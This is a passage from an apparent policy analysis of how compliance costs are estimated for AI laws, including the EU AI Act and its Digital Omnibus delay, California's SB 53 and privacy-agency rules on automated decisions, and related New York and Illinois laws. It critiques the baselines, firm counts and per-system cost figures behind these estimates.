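An average baseline also leaves out firms that don't exist yet. Mueller told Tech Monitor that if most companies already had quality management systems, the Act would favour them over newcomers, which start with nothing. He suggested that the Commission offer to reimburse firms if it believed they would have no such costs. A Commission spokesperson pointed instead to the support for new companies in the EU's Coordinated Plan on AI. Reimbursement would give firms a reason to inflate their claims, but Mueller was right that a newcomer's costs can't be inferred from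 what existing firms already do.

### Laws for frontier developers

The baseline matters most when a law covers a handful of companies that already do something similar to what it requires. California's SB 53 covers developers of the most capable AI models. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks (their procedures for handling severe risks) and transparency reports, and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (California Legislature, 2025). It also protects employees who report safety violations. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies. Several of them published safety frameworks before any law required it, including Anthropic and OpenAI in 2023 and Google DeepMind in 2024.

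The argument over cost began with an earlier bill, SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. OpenAI wrote to the bill's author that it would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. A California Assembly committee analysis called its requirements "not onerous", partly because they applied only to models that cost over $100 million to train. Neither claim came with an estimate of what a developer would spend. The California Legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 covers only the state's own spending, such as the Labor Commissioner's work on whistleblower cases.

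Claims about SB 1047 don't apply to SB 53, because SB 53 requires much less. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, SB 1047 would have required annual audits by outside assessors, the ability to shut a model down completely, and incident reports within 72 hours. SB 53 allows 15 days for incident reports, caps fines at $1 million per violation, and requires less disclosure from developers.

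Suppose, using invented figures, that a company with an existing safety framework employs 20 people to write and run it, at $400,000 each, and SB 53 makes it hire two more to handle reports and whistleblower complaints. Its safety procedures cost $8 million a year, but the law adds only $0.8 million. Across eight such companies, an opponent could report a gross cost of $64 million and a supporter a net cost of $6.4 million. A company with no framework would face close to the full $8 million when it came under the law. That would be at most 1.6% of its revenue, because the duty to publish a framework applies only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

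If the companies already publish frameworks, requiring them to do so can't improve safety much either. Any larger benefit has to come from the incident reports, the whistleblower protections and the fact that the duty is now binding. The last is probably the most important, because a company can abandon a voluntary framework when it becomes inconvenient, and the law removes that option. Removing it costs nothing while the company would have kept its framework anyway, but may cost a great deal if a competitor pulls ahead and the company wants to cut corners. A forecast based on today's practice misses both that cost and the benefit of stopping the company from cutting corners.

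New York and Illinois have similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Against a baseline that includes SB 53, New York's law mainly adds faster reporting and Illinois's mainly adds the audits. The audits are probably the largest new cost in any of the three laws, because companies must pay outsiders for work they may not have been buying.

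Adding up estimates for separate state laws can give the wrong total when the laws impose the same duty. Suppose a company spends $2 million a year writing and updating a framework that all three states require and that it would not produce voluntarily. An analyst who takes the laws in the order they took effect would assign $2 million to California and nothing to the other two states, which gives the correct total. Three analysts who each ignored the other states' laws would find $2 million apiece, or $6 million in total. If each instead put the other two laws in the baseline, they would all find a cost of zero.

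### Savings from costs that nobody has paid yet

Forecasters also need a baseline to measure the effect of repealing or delaying a rule. In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the AI Act, as part of a wider digital package. That package could save businesses up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, according to the European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025). The amendments are now law. The Council, which represents the member states, gave its final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The duties for the Act's listed high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. Those for AI in regulated products, such as lifts, start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliamentary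 Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the Commission's highest estimate of the savings was €429.5 million a year. Of this, €222.75 million came from dropping the duty to ensure that staff understand AI, known as AI literacy. Delaying the high-risk rules accounted for €68 million to €204 million, and extending small-business concessions to somewhat larger firms accounted for €2.5 million.

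The literacy saving concerns a duty that already applied, as Linklaters' *The EU Digital Omnibuses, AI and the Amish* points out, so firms could have been spending money on it. But a firm that trains its staff to prevent misuse of the software will keep training them without the duty, and will save nothing. If €222.75 million were the cost of all the training the duty required, and firms would have paid for 60% of it anyway, the real saving would be about €89 million. A government that deducts business-as-usual spending from the cost of a new rule must also deduct it from the saving when it removes a rule.

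The Commission's original estimate of €100 million to €500 million for all the main safeguards left out the literacy duty, because legislators added it after the 2021 proposal. By the Commission's later figures, that duty alone cost more than twice the low end of the range.

The delay is a harder case, because no firm had yet had to comply with the high-risk rules. Under the toolbox, staff are supposed to compare with the future under existing law, and under that law the duties were due to begin in August 2026. By that standard, avoiding a cost that firms haven't yet paid counts as a saving, even though postponing the rules saves nearly nothing compared with what firms were spending in November 2025. I think this is right in principle, since a law that is about to take effect is a real cost to the firms it covers.

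The size of the saving depends on which costs a delay avoids and which it only postpones. Suppose the high-risk duties cost €100 million to set up and €100 million a year to run. A delay of 16 months avoids about €133 million of running costs for good. It only postpones the set-up cost, which saves about €4 million at the Commission's 3% discount rate. The total saving is about €137 million, but a forecaster who treated the set-up cost as avoided would report €233 million. The saving ends when the duties begin, so it doesn't belong in a yearly total with permanent changes such as the end of the literacy duty. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, by the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), takes a similar view of the whole reform, arguing that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only bought itself time.

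Some firms had also spent the money already. The amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal nine days before the original deadline. A firm on schedule would have done most of the set-up work by then, so the delay would not have saved it the cost of that work.

The baseline included unusually high compliance costs because the technical standards were late. The EU had asked its standards bodies to write standards telling firms how to comply, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management systems, only in October 2026. The European Commission warned in its proposal that such delays could significantly increase compliance costs. The saving would be smaller against a baseline in which the standards had arrived on time, because part of it comes from sparing firms the cost of the delay.

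Niestadt also reports that the Commission now thinks several of its 2021 cost estimates for the Act, which put the maximum for a company at €10,000, may have been too low. A higher estimate of a rule's cost also raises the estimated saving from delaying it, so the Commission had a reason to prefer low figures in 2021 and high ones in 2025. The revision may well be correct, though, as the Commission had learned more by 2025.

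The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment for the amendments because it considered them technical. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal, describes the aim as meeting the same objectives at a lower cost. A 16-month delay can't fully do that if the high-risk rules prevent harm, because the harm they would have prevented in that time will occur. An estimate that counts only the savings leaves out this harm. The think tank Bruegel lists the Commission's recent simplification efforts among the significant exceptions to the Commission's usual assessment rules, and finds no evidence that burden-reduction programmes have had the desired effects.

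How the Commission counts savings affects other laws, because it has promised to offset new administrative burdens by cutting existing ones. US agencies face a stricter ten-for-one rule, created by the order that restored the 2003 circular. Under either system, an agency that counted a temporary delay as a permanent cut could use it to justify a new burden that lasts for decades.

Before adopting the proposal, the legislators also added new prohibitions, which apply from December 2026, and gave existing generative AI systems four months instead of six to start marking their output. The Commission's savings estimate is for the version it proposed, so it does not include either change.

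The Commission plans to evaluate the AI Act in 2029, when the duties for listed high-risk uses will have applied for no more than two years. Its staff will also have to choose a baseline for that evaluation. Under the toolbox, they can compare the results with the situation before the law, with the no-change scenario in the 2021 assessment, or with what the Commission expected the law to achieve by that date. Spending on AI safety has grown since 2021 for reasons unrelated to the Act, so if they used the situation before the law, they would attribute to the Act costs that firms would have had anyway.

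## Counting the firms and systems a rule covers

A forecaster also has to work out how many firms and systems a rule covers. Nobody keeps a list of the companies that use software to make hiring decisions, so forecasters estimate the number from other statistics or assume one. California, for example, published the calculations behind the forecast for its privacy rules, then halved that forecast a year later.

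The California Privacy Protection Agency, which voters created in 2020 to enforce the state's consumer privacy law, proposed the rules in November 2024. They would require some businesses to audit their cybersecurity every year and others to assess the risks before using personal data in certain ways. Businesses that used automated decision-making technology would have to tell people about it, usually let them opt out, and explain on request how it had affected them. The rules would also make smaller changes to existing privacy regulations.

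### How California counted 52,326 businesses

California requires an economic assessment of any rule whose impact exceeds $50 million in a year. In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment* (2024), Behnke, Chang and colleagues, economists at a Berkeley consultancy and California State University, Sacramento, estimated how many businesses each part of the package would cover.

| Rules | Businesses covered in the 2024 draft | Estimated number |
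|---|---|---|
| Privacy law as a whole | Revenue above about $28 million; or buys, sells or shares the data of at least 100,000 people or households a year; or earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing data | 52,326 |
| Cybersecurity audits | Earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing data; or has revenue above $28 million and processes the data of 250,000 people or households, or sensitive data on 50,000 people | 25,167 |
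| Risk assessments | Under the privacy law, and sells or shares data, processes sensitive data, uses automated technology for important decisions or extensive profiling, or trains certain AI on personal data | 13,082 to 52,326 |
| Automated decisions | Under the privacy law, and uses the technology for important decisions or extensive profiling, or trains certain kinds of it on personal data | 13,082 to 52,326 |

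Most private companies don't publish their revenue, so the economists inferred it from payrolls. If wages make up 40% of the value of an industry's output, a firm that pays $12 million in wages probably has revenue of about $30 million. Using this method, they counted 24,667 businesses above the revenue threshold.

They had no figures for the 100,000-person threshold, so they picked out the industries in which a firm could plausibly handle that much data and took every firm in them with fewer than 100 employees. The employee cutoff was a stand-in for revenue below $28 million. They assumed that all of these firms passed the threshold, which added 27,659 businesses, including the 500 data brokers registered with the agency.

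The economists acknowledged that this probably overstates the count substantially. If firms with fewer than five employees never reach the threshold, the number of smaller businesses falls from about 27,000 to 5,541, and the total from 52,326 to about 30,000. Later in the same document, when they estimate the cost of a rule on health data, they assume that the privacy law does not cover firms this small. But leaving them all out would undercount the firms covered. "Sharing" includes passing on data for targeted advertising, and 100,000 people a year is about 274 a day, which a two-person firm with a popular website could reach.

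Behnke and colleagues assumed in their baseline that every business already obeyed existing law, which greatly lowered their estimate for risk assessments. A full assessment usually requires months of work from several people, but the economists reasoned that laws against unfair business practices already require firms to weigh the harm from using data against the benefits. They therefore counted only 120 hours of organising and recording, or $6,768 per firm. They made no deduction for firms that already do similar assessments under Colorado's privacy law or GDPR, the EU's data protection law, because they did not want to guess how much those firms would save.

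### What makes up the $3.5 billion

| Part of the package | Businesses | First-year cost per business | First-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | 25,167 | $39,375 to $362,500 | $2,051 million |
| Automated decisions | 13,082 to 52,326 | $21,874 to $32,810 | $835 million |
| Changes to existing privacy rules | up to 52,326 | about $7,000 on average | $369 million |
| Risk assessments | 13,082 to 52,326 | $6,768 | $207 million |
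| All | 52,326 | about $66,000 on average | $3,462 million |

Only $835 million of the $3.5 billion total, less than a quarter, concerns automated decisions, so quoting the full figure as the cost of California's AI rules overstates that cost about fourfold. Most of the money goes on cybersecurity audits, which a business would have to carry out even if it used no AI.

The audit estimate uses the more reliable part of the count, the businesses with revenue above $28 million plus the 500 data brokers. The economists assumed that all of the larger businesses process enough data to need an audit, partly because people in the industry told them so. They had much less evidence for the automated-decision estimate. With no data on how many businesses used the technology, they calculated the cost if 25%, 50% or 100% did, which gave $358 million, $715 million and $1,431 million, and reported the average.

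Averaging the three scenarios is the same as assuming that 58% of businesses use the technology. Nothing in the assessment supports 58%, and the economists gave no reasons for choosing these scenarios. The 100% scenario is hard to believe because it counts every four-person firm. If the economists had chosen 10%, 25% and 50%, which would have been just as defensible, the average would have been about $405 million.

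They expected the changes to existing rules to have no continuing cost, and everything else to cost 15–30% as much in each later year as in the first. That brought the ten-year total to $9.725 billion.

### The businesses outside California

The California Chamber of Commerce wrote in its formal comments that the draft rules "drastically underestimate the costs" (CalChamber, 2025). It had commissioned a review by two consultants, Genest and Williams (2024), whose *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA* objected that the count includes only businesses with employees in California. The consultants wrote that this leaves out tens of thousands of companies elsewhere that sell to Californians, and that including them could add several billion dollars to the first-year cost.

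The economists had deliberately counted only firms with a physical presence in California, because that is how they read the state law's requirement to assess the impact on "California business enterprises". Genest and Williams replied that the requirement also covers jobs and investment in California. They argued that out-of-state sellers might leave the market to avoid the costs, leaving Californians with less choice and higher prices.

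The consultants' figure is plausible. The average first-year cost is about $66,000 per business, so 30,000 more businesses of the same kind would add about $2 billion. But the consultants gave no source for "tens of thousands", and the calculation assumes the added businesses are as large as the Californian ones. They also didn't mention the very small firms that the count probably includes by mistake. Those firms owe no audits, so removing about 21,000 of them would cut the first-year cost by only about $0.6 billion. On balance, the consultants are probably right that the rules would cost business as a whole more than $3.5 billion.

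Whether to count out-of-state firms depends on the purpose of the estimate. They belong in an estimate of what the rule costs everyone who must obey it. An estimate of the effect on California's economy should include only the part of the cost that reaches Californians through prices, choice and jobs, which is much harder to calculate. The same question arises for the EU's AI Act, which also applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe.

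The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, which it signed in August 2025, still counts 52,326 businesses and describes them as all California businesses under the privacy law. The agency also warns in the form that the rules may divert some business to competitors in other states. That seems inconsistent, because a competitor that sells to enough Californians has to follow the same rules.

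### How the forecast fell by 64%

In April 2025 the agency's board told its staff to narrow the rules. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, the revised draft cut the estimated first-year cost from over $3.4 billion to about $1.2 billion. The National Law Review's *Revised Draft California Privacy Regulations Lessen Impact on Business* (2025) reports a saving of 64% overall and 83% for the rules on automated decisions.

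The new text changed three definitions that matter for the count:

- **Automated decision-making technology** had included software that helps people to decide. It now means software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so that a business uses the output "to make a decision without human involvement".
- **Significant decisions** no longer include those about insurance, criminal justice or essential goods such as groceries. Decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare remain.
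- **Extensive profiling**, which had included behavioural advertising, dropped out as a reason for a business to fall under the rules on automated decisions. So did training the technology on personal data.

These changes explain less than a third of the 64%. In the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, written after the board adopted the rules in July 2025, the agency listed every adjustment it had made to the estimate. Applying them to the economists' original figures gives a new first-year cost of $1.24 billion, which is 64% lower, so this breakdown is probably close to the agency's own:

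| Adjustment | First-year saving |
|---|---|
| The rules on automated decisions cover 10% of businesses, not an average of 58% | $691 million |
| Businesses with revenue below $100 million do their first audit later | $544 million |
| All businesses, not just some, already use a security framework | $533 million |
| An audit takes 25% fewer hours | $380 million |
| The agency drops some changes to existing privacy rules | $52 million |
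| Risk assessments cover 2% fewer businesses and take 10% fewer hours | $24 million |
| Total | $2,224 million |

The $544 million mostly reflects postponed audits. The largest businesses must finish their first audit by April 2028, those with revenue of $50 million to $100 million by April 2029, and the rest by April 2030.

The $533 million comes from a change to the baseline, not to the rules. In 2024 the economists had asked people in the industry how many firms already used a recognised security framework, which makes an audit about 30% cheaper. The answers ranged from 10% of firms with revenue below $100 million to 50% of those above $1 billion. In 2025 the agency decided that the law already required reasonable security and that every business should therefore have been using a framework. It assumed that they all complied and included the 30% in the baseline for all of them. A business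 without a framework will still pay the full price of its first audit.

After the revision, the agency raised its ten-year estimate of the benefits of reduced cybercrime from $186 billion to $282 billion instead of lowering it to match, although the audits would now start later. Genest and Williams had already complained about a similar inconsistency in the 2024 assessment, which assumed that risk assessments would hardly change what businesses do when it counted costs, but would prevent a lot of cybercrime when it counted benefits.

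The ten-year total fell by half, from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. The agency broke down only the new total, but the old one can be divided in proportion to first-year costs because the economists used the same 15–30% range for all continuing costs.

| Part of the package | 2024 draft, ten years | 2025 rules, ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity audits | about $6.2 billion | $3.4 billion |
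| Automated decisions | about $2.5 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Risk assessments | about $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Changes to existing privacy rules | $0.4 billion | $0.3 billion |
| All | $9.7 billion | $4.8 billion |

Automated decisions account for about $2.1 billion of the $4.9 billion ten-year saving. This is a larger share than in the first year because most of the postponed audits still take place within the ten years, so postponing them accounts for only 9% of the total.

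The 83% cut for automated decisions comes entirely from lowering the share of businesses covered from 58% to 10%. The agency did not count the savings from the duties it removed, such as testing face-recognition systems for accuracy and discrimination. It based the 10%, or 5,233 businesses, on its "knowledge and expertise" about how businesses use the technology. That may be a reasonable guess, but so was 25%, the lowest of the economists' three scenarios. If 25% was the right share under the old definition, narrowing it saved $215 million in the first year, not $691 million. The rest of the apparent saving would come from correcting an initial share that was too high.

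The revision also produced an odd comparison in the agency's official form, which must show the cost of alternatives to the rule. The form lists $4.8 billion for the adopted rules and $7.8 billion, about 60% more, for a "less stringent" alternative. The agency had devised that alternative as a weaker version of the 2024 draft, and it seems to have kept the old cost assumptions for it.

### Staying outside a rule by adding a person

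Under the final definition, a business can avoid the rules on automated decisions by involving a human in each decision. That person must know how to interpret the software's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

Commenters disagreed about how many businesses this would exempt. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, which summarises the comments and the agency's replies, shows that some business groups still thought the definition was broad enough to cover hiring platforms, inventory systems and other ordinary software. Other critics warned that businesses could escape the rule by adding a token human reviewer. They said employers had already done this to avoid New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates automated hiring tools, and that people tend to trust a machine's recommendation too much to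 act as a real check.

The California Privacy Protection Agency replied that a business can't simply declare itself exempt, and that analysing the output includes spending the necessary time on it. It also refused to exempt "search term software", which recruiters use to filter applicants by keyword, because a business could use it to make a hiring decision with nobody involved. This is a fairly strict reading of the rule. But a regulator will rarely see how much effort a reviewer makes inside the company, so the number of businesses that comply could be well below the number the rule covers.

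The agency's estimate also leaves out what businesses spend to avoid the rule legitimately. Suppose a company uses software to screen 10,000 job applications a year. Having a person review each one for six minutes would take 1,000 hours and cost $30,000 a year at $30 an hour. Complying would cost about $27,000 in the first year and $4,000 to $8,000 a year after that, so this company would probably comply. A company with 500 applications a year could have a person review them all for $1,500, which is less than it would cost to comply.

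If most businesses reason this way, small users will use human reviewers to avoid the rule, and large users will stay under it. The rule could then cover 10% of businesses but a much higher share of automated decisions. The reviewers' wages would still be a cost of the rule, even though the businesses paying them are no longer counted. The reviewers would also provide some of the rule's benefit, since more people would have a human look at their application.

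None of these predictions has been tested against actual outcomes yet. The new obligations began to take effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2025), but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions.

### How many AI systems are high-risk in the EU?

In the EU, the equivalent of California's 10% is the share of AI systems that the AI Act treats as high-risk. The European Commission assumed this share was 5–15%, while Mueller argued that the sectors on the Act's list make up as much as 35% of the economy.

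The Commission's range is compatible with the 35% figure. If AI is spread evenly across the economy and 35% of it is in listed sectors, the range implies that 14–43% of the systems in those sectors are high-risk. That is plausible, but more than 35% of all systems could be high-risk, because recruitment is a listed use and companies in every sector recruit.

Classifying real systems is a better way to estimate how many a rule covers than looking at sectors. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes the use of AI in business, used the draft law to classify 106 AI systems used in companies. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, and it could not classify the remaining 40%. The true high-risk share in its sample could therefore be anywhere from 18% to 58%. In a 2022 survey of 113 European AI start-ups, 33% expected their own products to count as high-risk.

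Putting these shares into the Commission's own calculation, which started from about €3 billion for all AI in 2025, shows how much depends on them:

| Share of AI that is high-risk | Source of the share | Cost in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 5–15% | Commission's assumption | €150 million to €450 million |
| 18% | appliedAI, clear cases only | €540 million |
| 33% | Start-ups' own expectations | €990 million |
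| 58% | appliedAI, if every unclear case is high-risk | €1.7 billion |

Even the lowest surveyed share is above the Commission's range, which is decent evidence that the range was too low for the law as proposed. But neither survey establishes the real share. appliedAI chose systems that companies use for functions such as human resources and finance, rather than a random sample of all AI. Both surveys also counted systems or firms, whereas the Commission applied its share to spending. If high-risk systems cost more than average to build, 18% of systems could account for more than 18% of spending, and if they cost less, they could account for less.

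The start-ups' 33% is probably too high. Firms that worry about a law are more likely to answer a survey about it, and a founder who hasn't read the list closely may assume that anything in healthcare or education is on it. Counting firms also gives a higher figure than counting systems. If 10% of systems are high-risk and each firm sells four unrelated ones, about 34% of firms will have at least one high-risk system. Most start-ups sell fewer than four, so this explains only part of the gap. Some founders may also have made the opposite mistake, assuming that a product isn't high-risk because it has never caused trouble.

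Whether the unclear cases count as high-risk depends on how lawyers and regulators read the text. The final law made many of them easier to exclude. A system on the list of uses is no longer high-risk if it doesn't materially influence the decision, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment. Systems that profile people can't use this exemption. Software that sorts job applications by language might qualify, but software that scores the applicants would not. Both surveys predate this change, so the high-risk share under the adopted law is probably lower than their figures.

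Companies first decide for themselves whether a system is high-risk, and they save money if they conclude that it is not. Some will redesign a product so that a person makes the final choice, remove the feature that scores people, or forbid customers to use a general tool for hiring. These responses reduce the number of high-risk systems, but an estimate that multiplies that number by compliance spending per system omits their costs, such as a less useful product or a lost sale. A cautious company may instead treat a doubtful system as high-risk because a bank that wants to buy it insists on the paperwork. So the number of systems whose makers pay for compliance may be higher or lower than the number the law covers.

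### What counts as AI

A forecaster needs to know which systems a rule counts as AI before estimating what share of them is high-risk. The Commission's 2021 proposal defined AI by a list of techniques that included statistical methods and systems built from hand-written rules as well as machine learning. On a literal reading, that covered some credit-scoring formulas that banks had used for decades. The final Act instead defines an AI system by its ability to infer from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, and its preamble excludes systems that only follow rules written by people.

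A broader definition of AI covers more systems, but it can lower the share that are high-risk. Suppose a country has 1,000 machine-learning systems, of which 100 are high-risk. A broader definition adds 2,000 older programs, including 50 that are high-risk. The number of high-risk systems rises from 100 to 150, but their share falls from 10% to 5%. A forecaster who measured 10% under the narrow definition and applied it to all 3,000 systems would count 300 high-risk systems, twice the true number.

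The AI Act forecasts risk combining figures based on different definitions of AI. Renda and colleagues took their spending figures from market research firms, whose definitions of AI already differed widely, but the 10% high-risk share referred to AI as the law would define it. When legislators narrowed the legal definition, the market figures stayed the same. A forecaster updating the estimate would have to work out how much of the market the new definition excludes, then measure the high-risk share again within what is left.

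California avoided some of this by deleting the words "artificial intelligence" from its rules. One commenter feared that companies would then call their software AI to escape the rules. The California Privacy Protection Agency answered that the rules apply to any technology that uses computation to replace human decisions about people, whether or not it uses AI. Even an everyday tool such as a calculator is covered if it replaces the human decision. This makes the rules harder to evade by relabelling software, but the number of covered firms and systems is also harder to estimate, because no market forecast measures how often businesses let software make the final decision.

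## Pricing compliance for a single firm

A forecaster also needs a unit cost to turn a count of firms or systems into a total cost. Forecasters estimate it in five main ways, each of which tends to miss something.

| Method | What the forecaster does | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Timed tasks | Lists the tasks, estimates the hours and multiplies them by a wage | Rework, confusion about the rules, outside lawyers |
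| Expert interviews | Asks someone who has done similar work what it would cost | Firms that differ from the expert's own |
| Surveys of affected firms | Asks firms what they expect to pay | What they would have spent anyway, and duties they haven't noticed |
| Analogy | Borrows the cost of complying with another law | Whatever is new about the rule |
| Records of spending | Adds up what firms paid | Staff time that nobody logged, and firms that dropped a product instead of complying |

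For the AI Act, Renda and colleagues used every method except records of spending, which could not exist before there was a law.

### The wage

Their €29,277 per system depends heavily on the hourly wage, because it enters the sum twice. It sets the cost of the 343 hours of timed tasks, and also of the part-time employee, whose €12,800 is 400 hours at €32. Only €5,500 of purchases stays fixed:

**unit cost = €5,500 + 743 hours × hourly wage**

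| Hourly wage | Unit cost | Share of the €170,000 system |
|---|---|---|
| €32 | €29,277 | 17% |
| €50 | €42,700 | 25% |
| €64 | €53,100 | 31% |
| €100 | €79,800 | 47% |

The workshop experts had good reason to object to €32. A sector-wide EU average would suit AI staff only if AI developers were spread evenly across the EU and earned the same as other workers in the sector. Neither seems likely, so a unit cost of €40,000 to €50,000 is probably closer to what the tasks listed in the study would cost.

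Hiring a consultant for 50 of the 343 hours would raise the unit cost by €10,900, even at €250 an hour, the lowest rate the team heard. Doubling the wage for all 343 hours would add about as much.

### Borrowing a price from another law

The team's estimate for outside certification, €23,000 per system, relies partly on an analogy with laptops. They had no data on how long it takes to write the technical file for an AI system, so they used the 150 hours it takes for a laptop, which costs €4,800 at €32 an hour. An expert in medical devices told them that a small firm might spend €10,000 to €30,000 on such a file, including internal testing.

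They then compared the €23,000 with the cost of other certificates. A French security certificate for IT products costs €25,000 to €35,000, and a Dutch one about €40,000. Assessing a lift costs €25,200 to €31,000, and assessing gardening equipment costs €6,230 or more. They concluded that their estimate was consistent with these costs, but almost any plausible figure would have been consistent with a range from €6,000 to €40,000. Their table also includes an air conditioner maker that paid €234,702 a year for several products, but they left that figure out of the range.

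Analogy works worst for testing, the newest part of the work. Testing costs in the comparison ran from €100 to €1 million, and the team assumed €10,000 for a company that already had the equipment. The workshop experts thought testing would cost more, at least in the early years, because there were no common procedures for testing AI.

### Where the €400,000 came from

Mueller's claim that a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product comes from a different part of the study. Renda and colleagues interviewed Koen Cobbaert, a specialist in health software at Philips, about what EU medical device law costs. He described a company with 100 employees that puts one device on the market. The company needs a quality management system, and outside auditors check both the system and the product. The team converted his answers into costs for AI:

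| Item | No quality system yet | Quality system in place |
|---|---|---|
| Set up or upgrade the quality system | €80,100–160,100 | €5,380 |
| Train staff | €1,600 | €1,070 |
| Outside audit of the system | €32,550–65,100 | €32,550–65,100 |
| Set up and audit an information security system | €62,550 | €62,550 |
| Prepare documents for the auditors | €3,200 | €3,200 |
| Documents and outside review for one product | €13,000–37,500 | €13,000–37,500 |
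| First year's upkeep | €71,400 | €71,400 |
| Total for the first year | €264,400–401,450 | €189,150–246,200 |

(The study's own table has the two column headings the wrong way round, but its text makes clear which is which.)

CEPS thought Mueller had probably added the highest set-up cost, €330,050, to the yearly upkeep of €71,400. The total, €401,450, is consistent with Mueller's figure. It is the most a company starting from nothing would pay in its first year. A second product would add only €13,000 to €37,500. Over five years, a company with one product would pay an average of €110,000 to €137,000 a year.

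The figure is also for a bigger company than the one Mueller described. According to Tech Monitor, his small business has up to 50 employees or €10 million in turnover. Renda and colleagues estimated the cost for a company with 50 employees by treating half of most costs as fixed and scaling the other half with the number of staff. The result is €216,000 to €319,000 for a company without a quality system and €159,000 to €202,000 for a company with one. Mueller's figure is about a quarter higher than the study's highest estimate for that size.

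The estimates for small firms are less reliable than the estimate for a firm with 100 employees, because €62,400 of the upkeep is the salary of a full-time compliance officer, which the team treated as fixed. Under their formula, a ten-person start-up would pay €177,000 to €252,000 in the first year and hire an eleventh person to work full-time on compliance. A start-up that size would more likely give the job to a founder or buy a few days of advice a month.

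The study also includes the €62,400 for companies that already have a quality system, although it describes that cost as indistinguishable from business as usual for them. Without it, the first-year cost for a 100-employee company that already has a system falls to between €126,750 and €183,800.

CEPS replied to Mueller that only a company with no quality management system pays the full cost, that costs fall once the system exists, and that only providers of high-risk systems need one. The last point contradicts Mueller's press release, which applied the €400,000 to a firm that "deploys" a high-risk system. Under the Act, a clinic that buys diagnostic software does not need a quality management system for it. CEPS still accepted that these were "relevant costs, especially for SMEs" (small and medium-sized enterprises). A Commission official told Tech Monitor that Mueller's claim was false.

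Neither side mentioned that the estimate assumes outside audits, which the Commission's proposal did not require of most suppliers. Without the auditors' fees, the range for a company with no quality system falls to €187,000–€287,000 for 100 people and €156,000–€231,000 for 50. Both ranges are well below €400,000 but many times the €6,000 to €7,000 per system that the Commission used, which excludes the cost of a quality system. For a start-up selling its first high-risk product, Mueller's figure was probably closer to the actual cost than the Commission's.

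These estimates all rest on one expert's experience in one industry. The team tested them at the workshop, where six of the 11 people who answered a short survey considered them the most realistic. That gives them some support, but a company that makes software for sorting job applications may need far less than a maker of medical devices, whose customers and regulators have expected thorough documentation for decades.

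Later papers cite the €400,000 figure without most of its conditions. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) gives it as the possible cost of bringing "some AI systems and models" into compliance, and *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) gives it as the cost for some types of AI system. The figure was mainly the cost of a company-wide quality system, but both papers present it as the cost of a single AI system. A forecaster who multiplied it by the number of high-risk systems would count the quality system five times for a company with five such products.

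### Asking the firms

An alternative is to ask the companies that will have to comply, but in the early years many of them could not answer. For *Sandboxing the AI Act*, the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE had nine start-ups and small firms interviewed in March and April 2023, mostly through their chief executives. All nine were nominees for its own start-up award. The report gives no cost figure because the companies could not estimate one from an unfinished text. About two-thirds had only a basic knowledge of the proposal. The companies expected to pay for certificates and new staff, such as a quality manager, but thought the biggest cost would be diverting people from product development. Wages and auditors' invoices do not fully measure that cost. If an engineer earning €32 an hour would otherwise have been building something worth €60 an hour to the company, each hour of compliance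 costs it €60.

For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI, with between five and about 4,000 staff. Some expected to spend about €100,000 a year on compliance staff, plus 10–20% of the founders' or managers' time. A medical technology company expected certification to cost more than €200,000, and legal technology companies estimated their annual compliance costs at €200,000 to €300,000.

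These figures are useful because they come from people who set budgets, but they are expectations, and the paper doesn't say what each company would have spent without the Act. The medical technology company would need to certify its devices under EU law anyway, so its extra cost depends on how much of that work it can reuse. The sample was not random, and it included defence companies to see whether the standards would affect them indirectly. Kilian runs a company that tests AI systems, and Ebel works there.

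Kilian and colleagues thought such costs might be reasonable for providers of high-risk systems. They worried more about companies outside the high-risk rules, which may comply voluntarily to reassure customers.

A much larger estimate appeared in March 2026, when Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of DIGITALEUROPE, wrote in The Parliament Magazine that a 50-person company could face initial costs of €320,000 to €600,000, and then up to €150,000 a year. Her footnotes show where both ends of the initial range come from. The lower figure is the top of Renda and colleagues' range for a company with 50 employees and no quality system. The upper figure is the sum of the €300,000, €200,000 and €100,000 in the German study.

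Those three amounts came from different kinds of company, and none of the interviewees reported a bill of €600,000. Their sum is called "initial" but combines annual costs with a certification fee, and a further annual cost is then added to it. The Renda figure already includes the first year's upkeep. The range is therefore a poor guide to what a 50-person company would pay, although a few may well pay that much.

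### One model company, four answers

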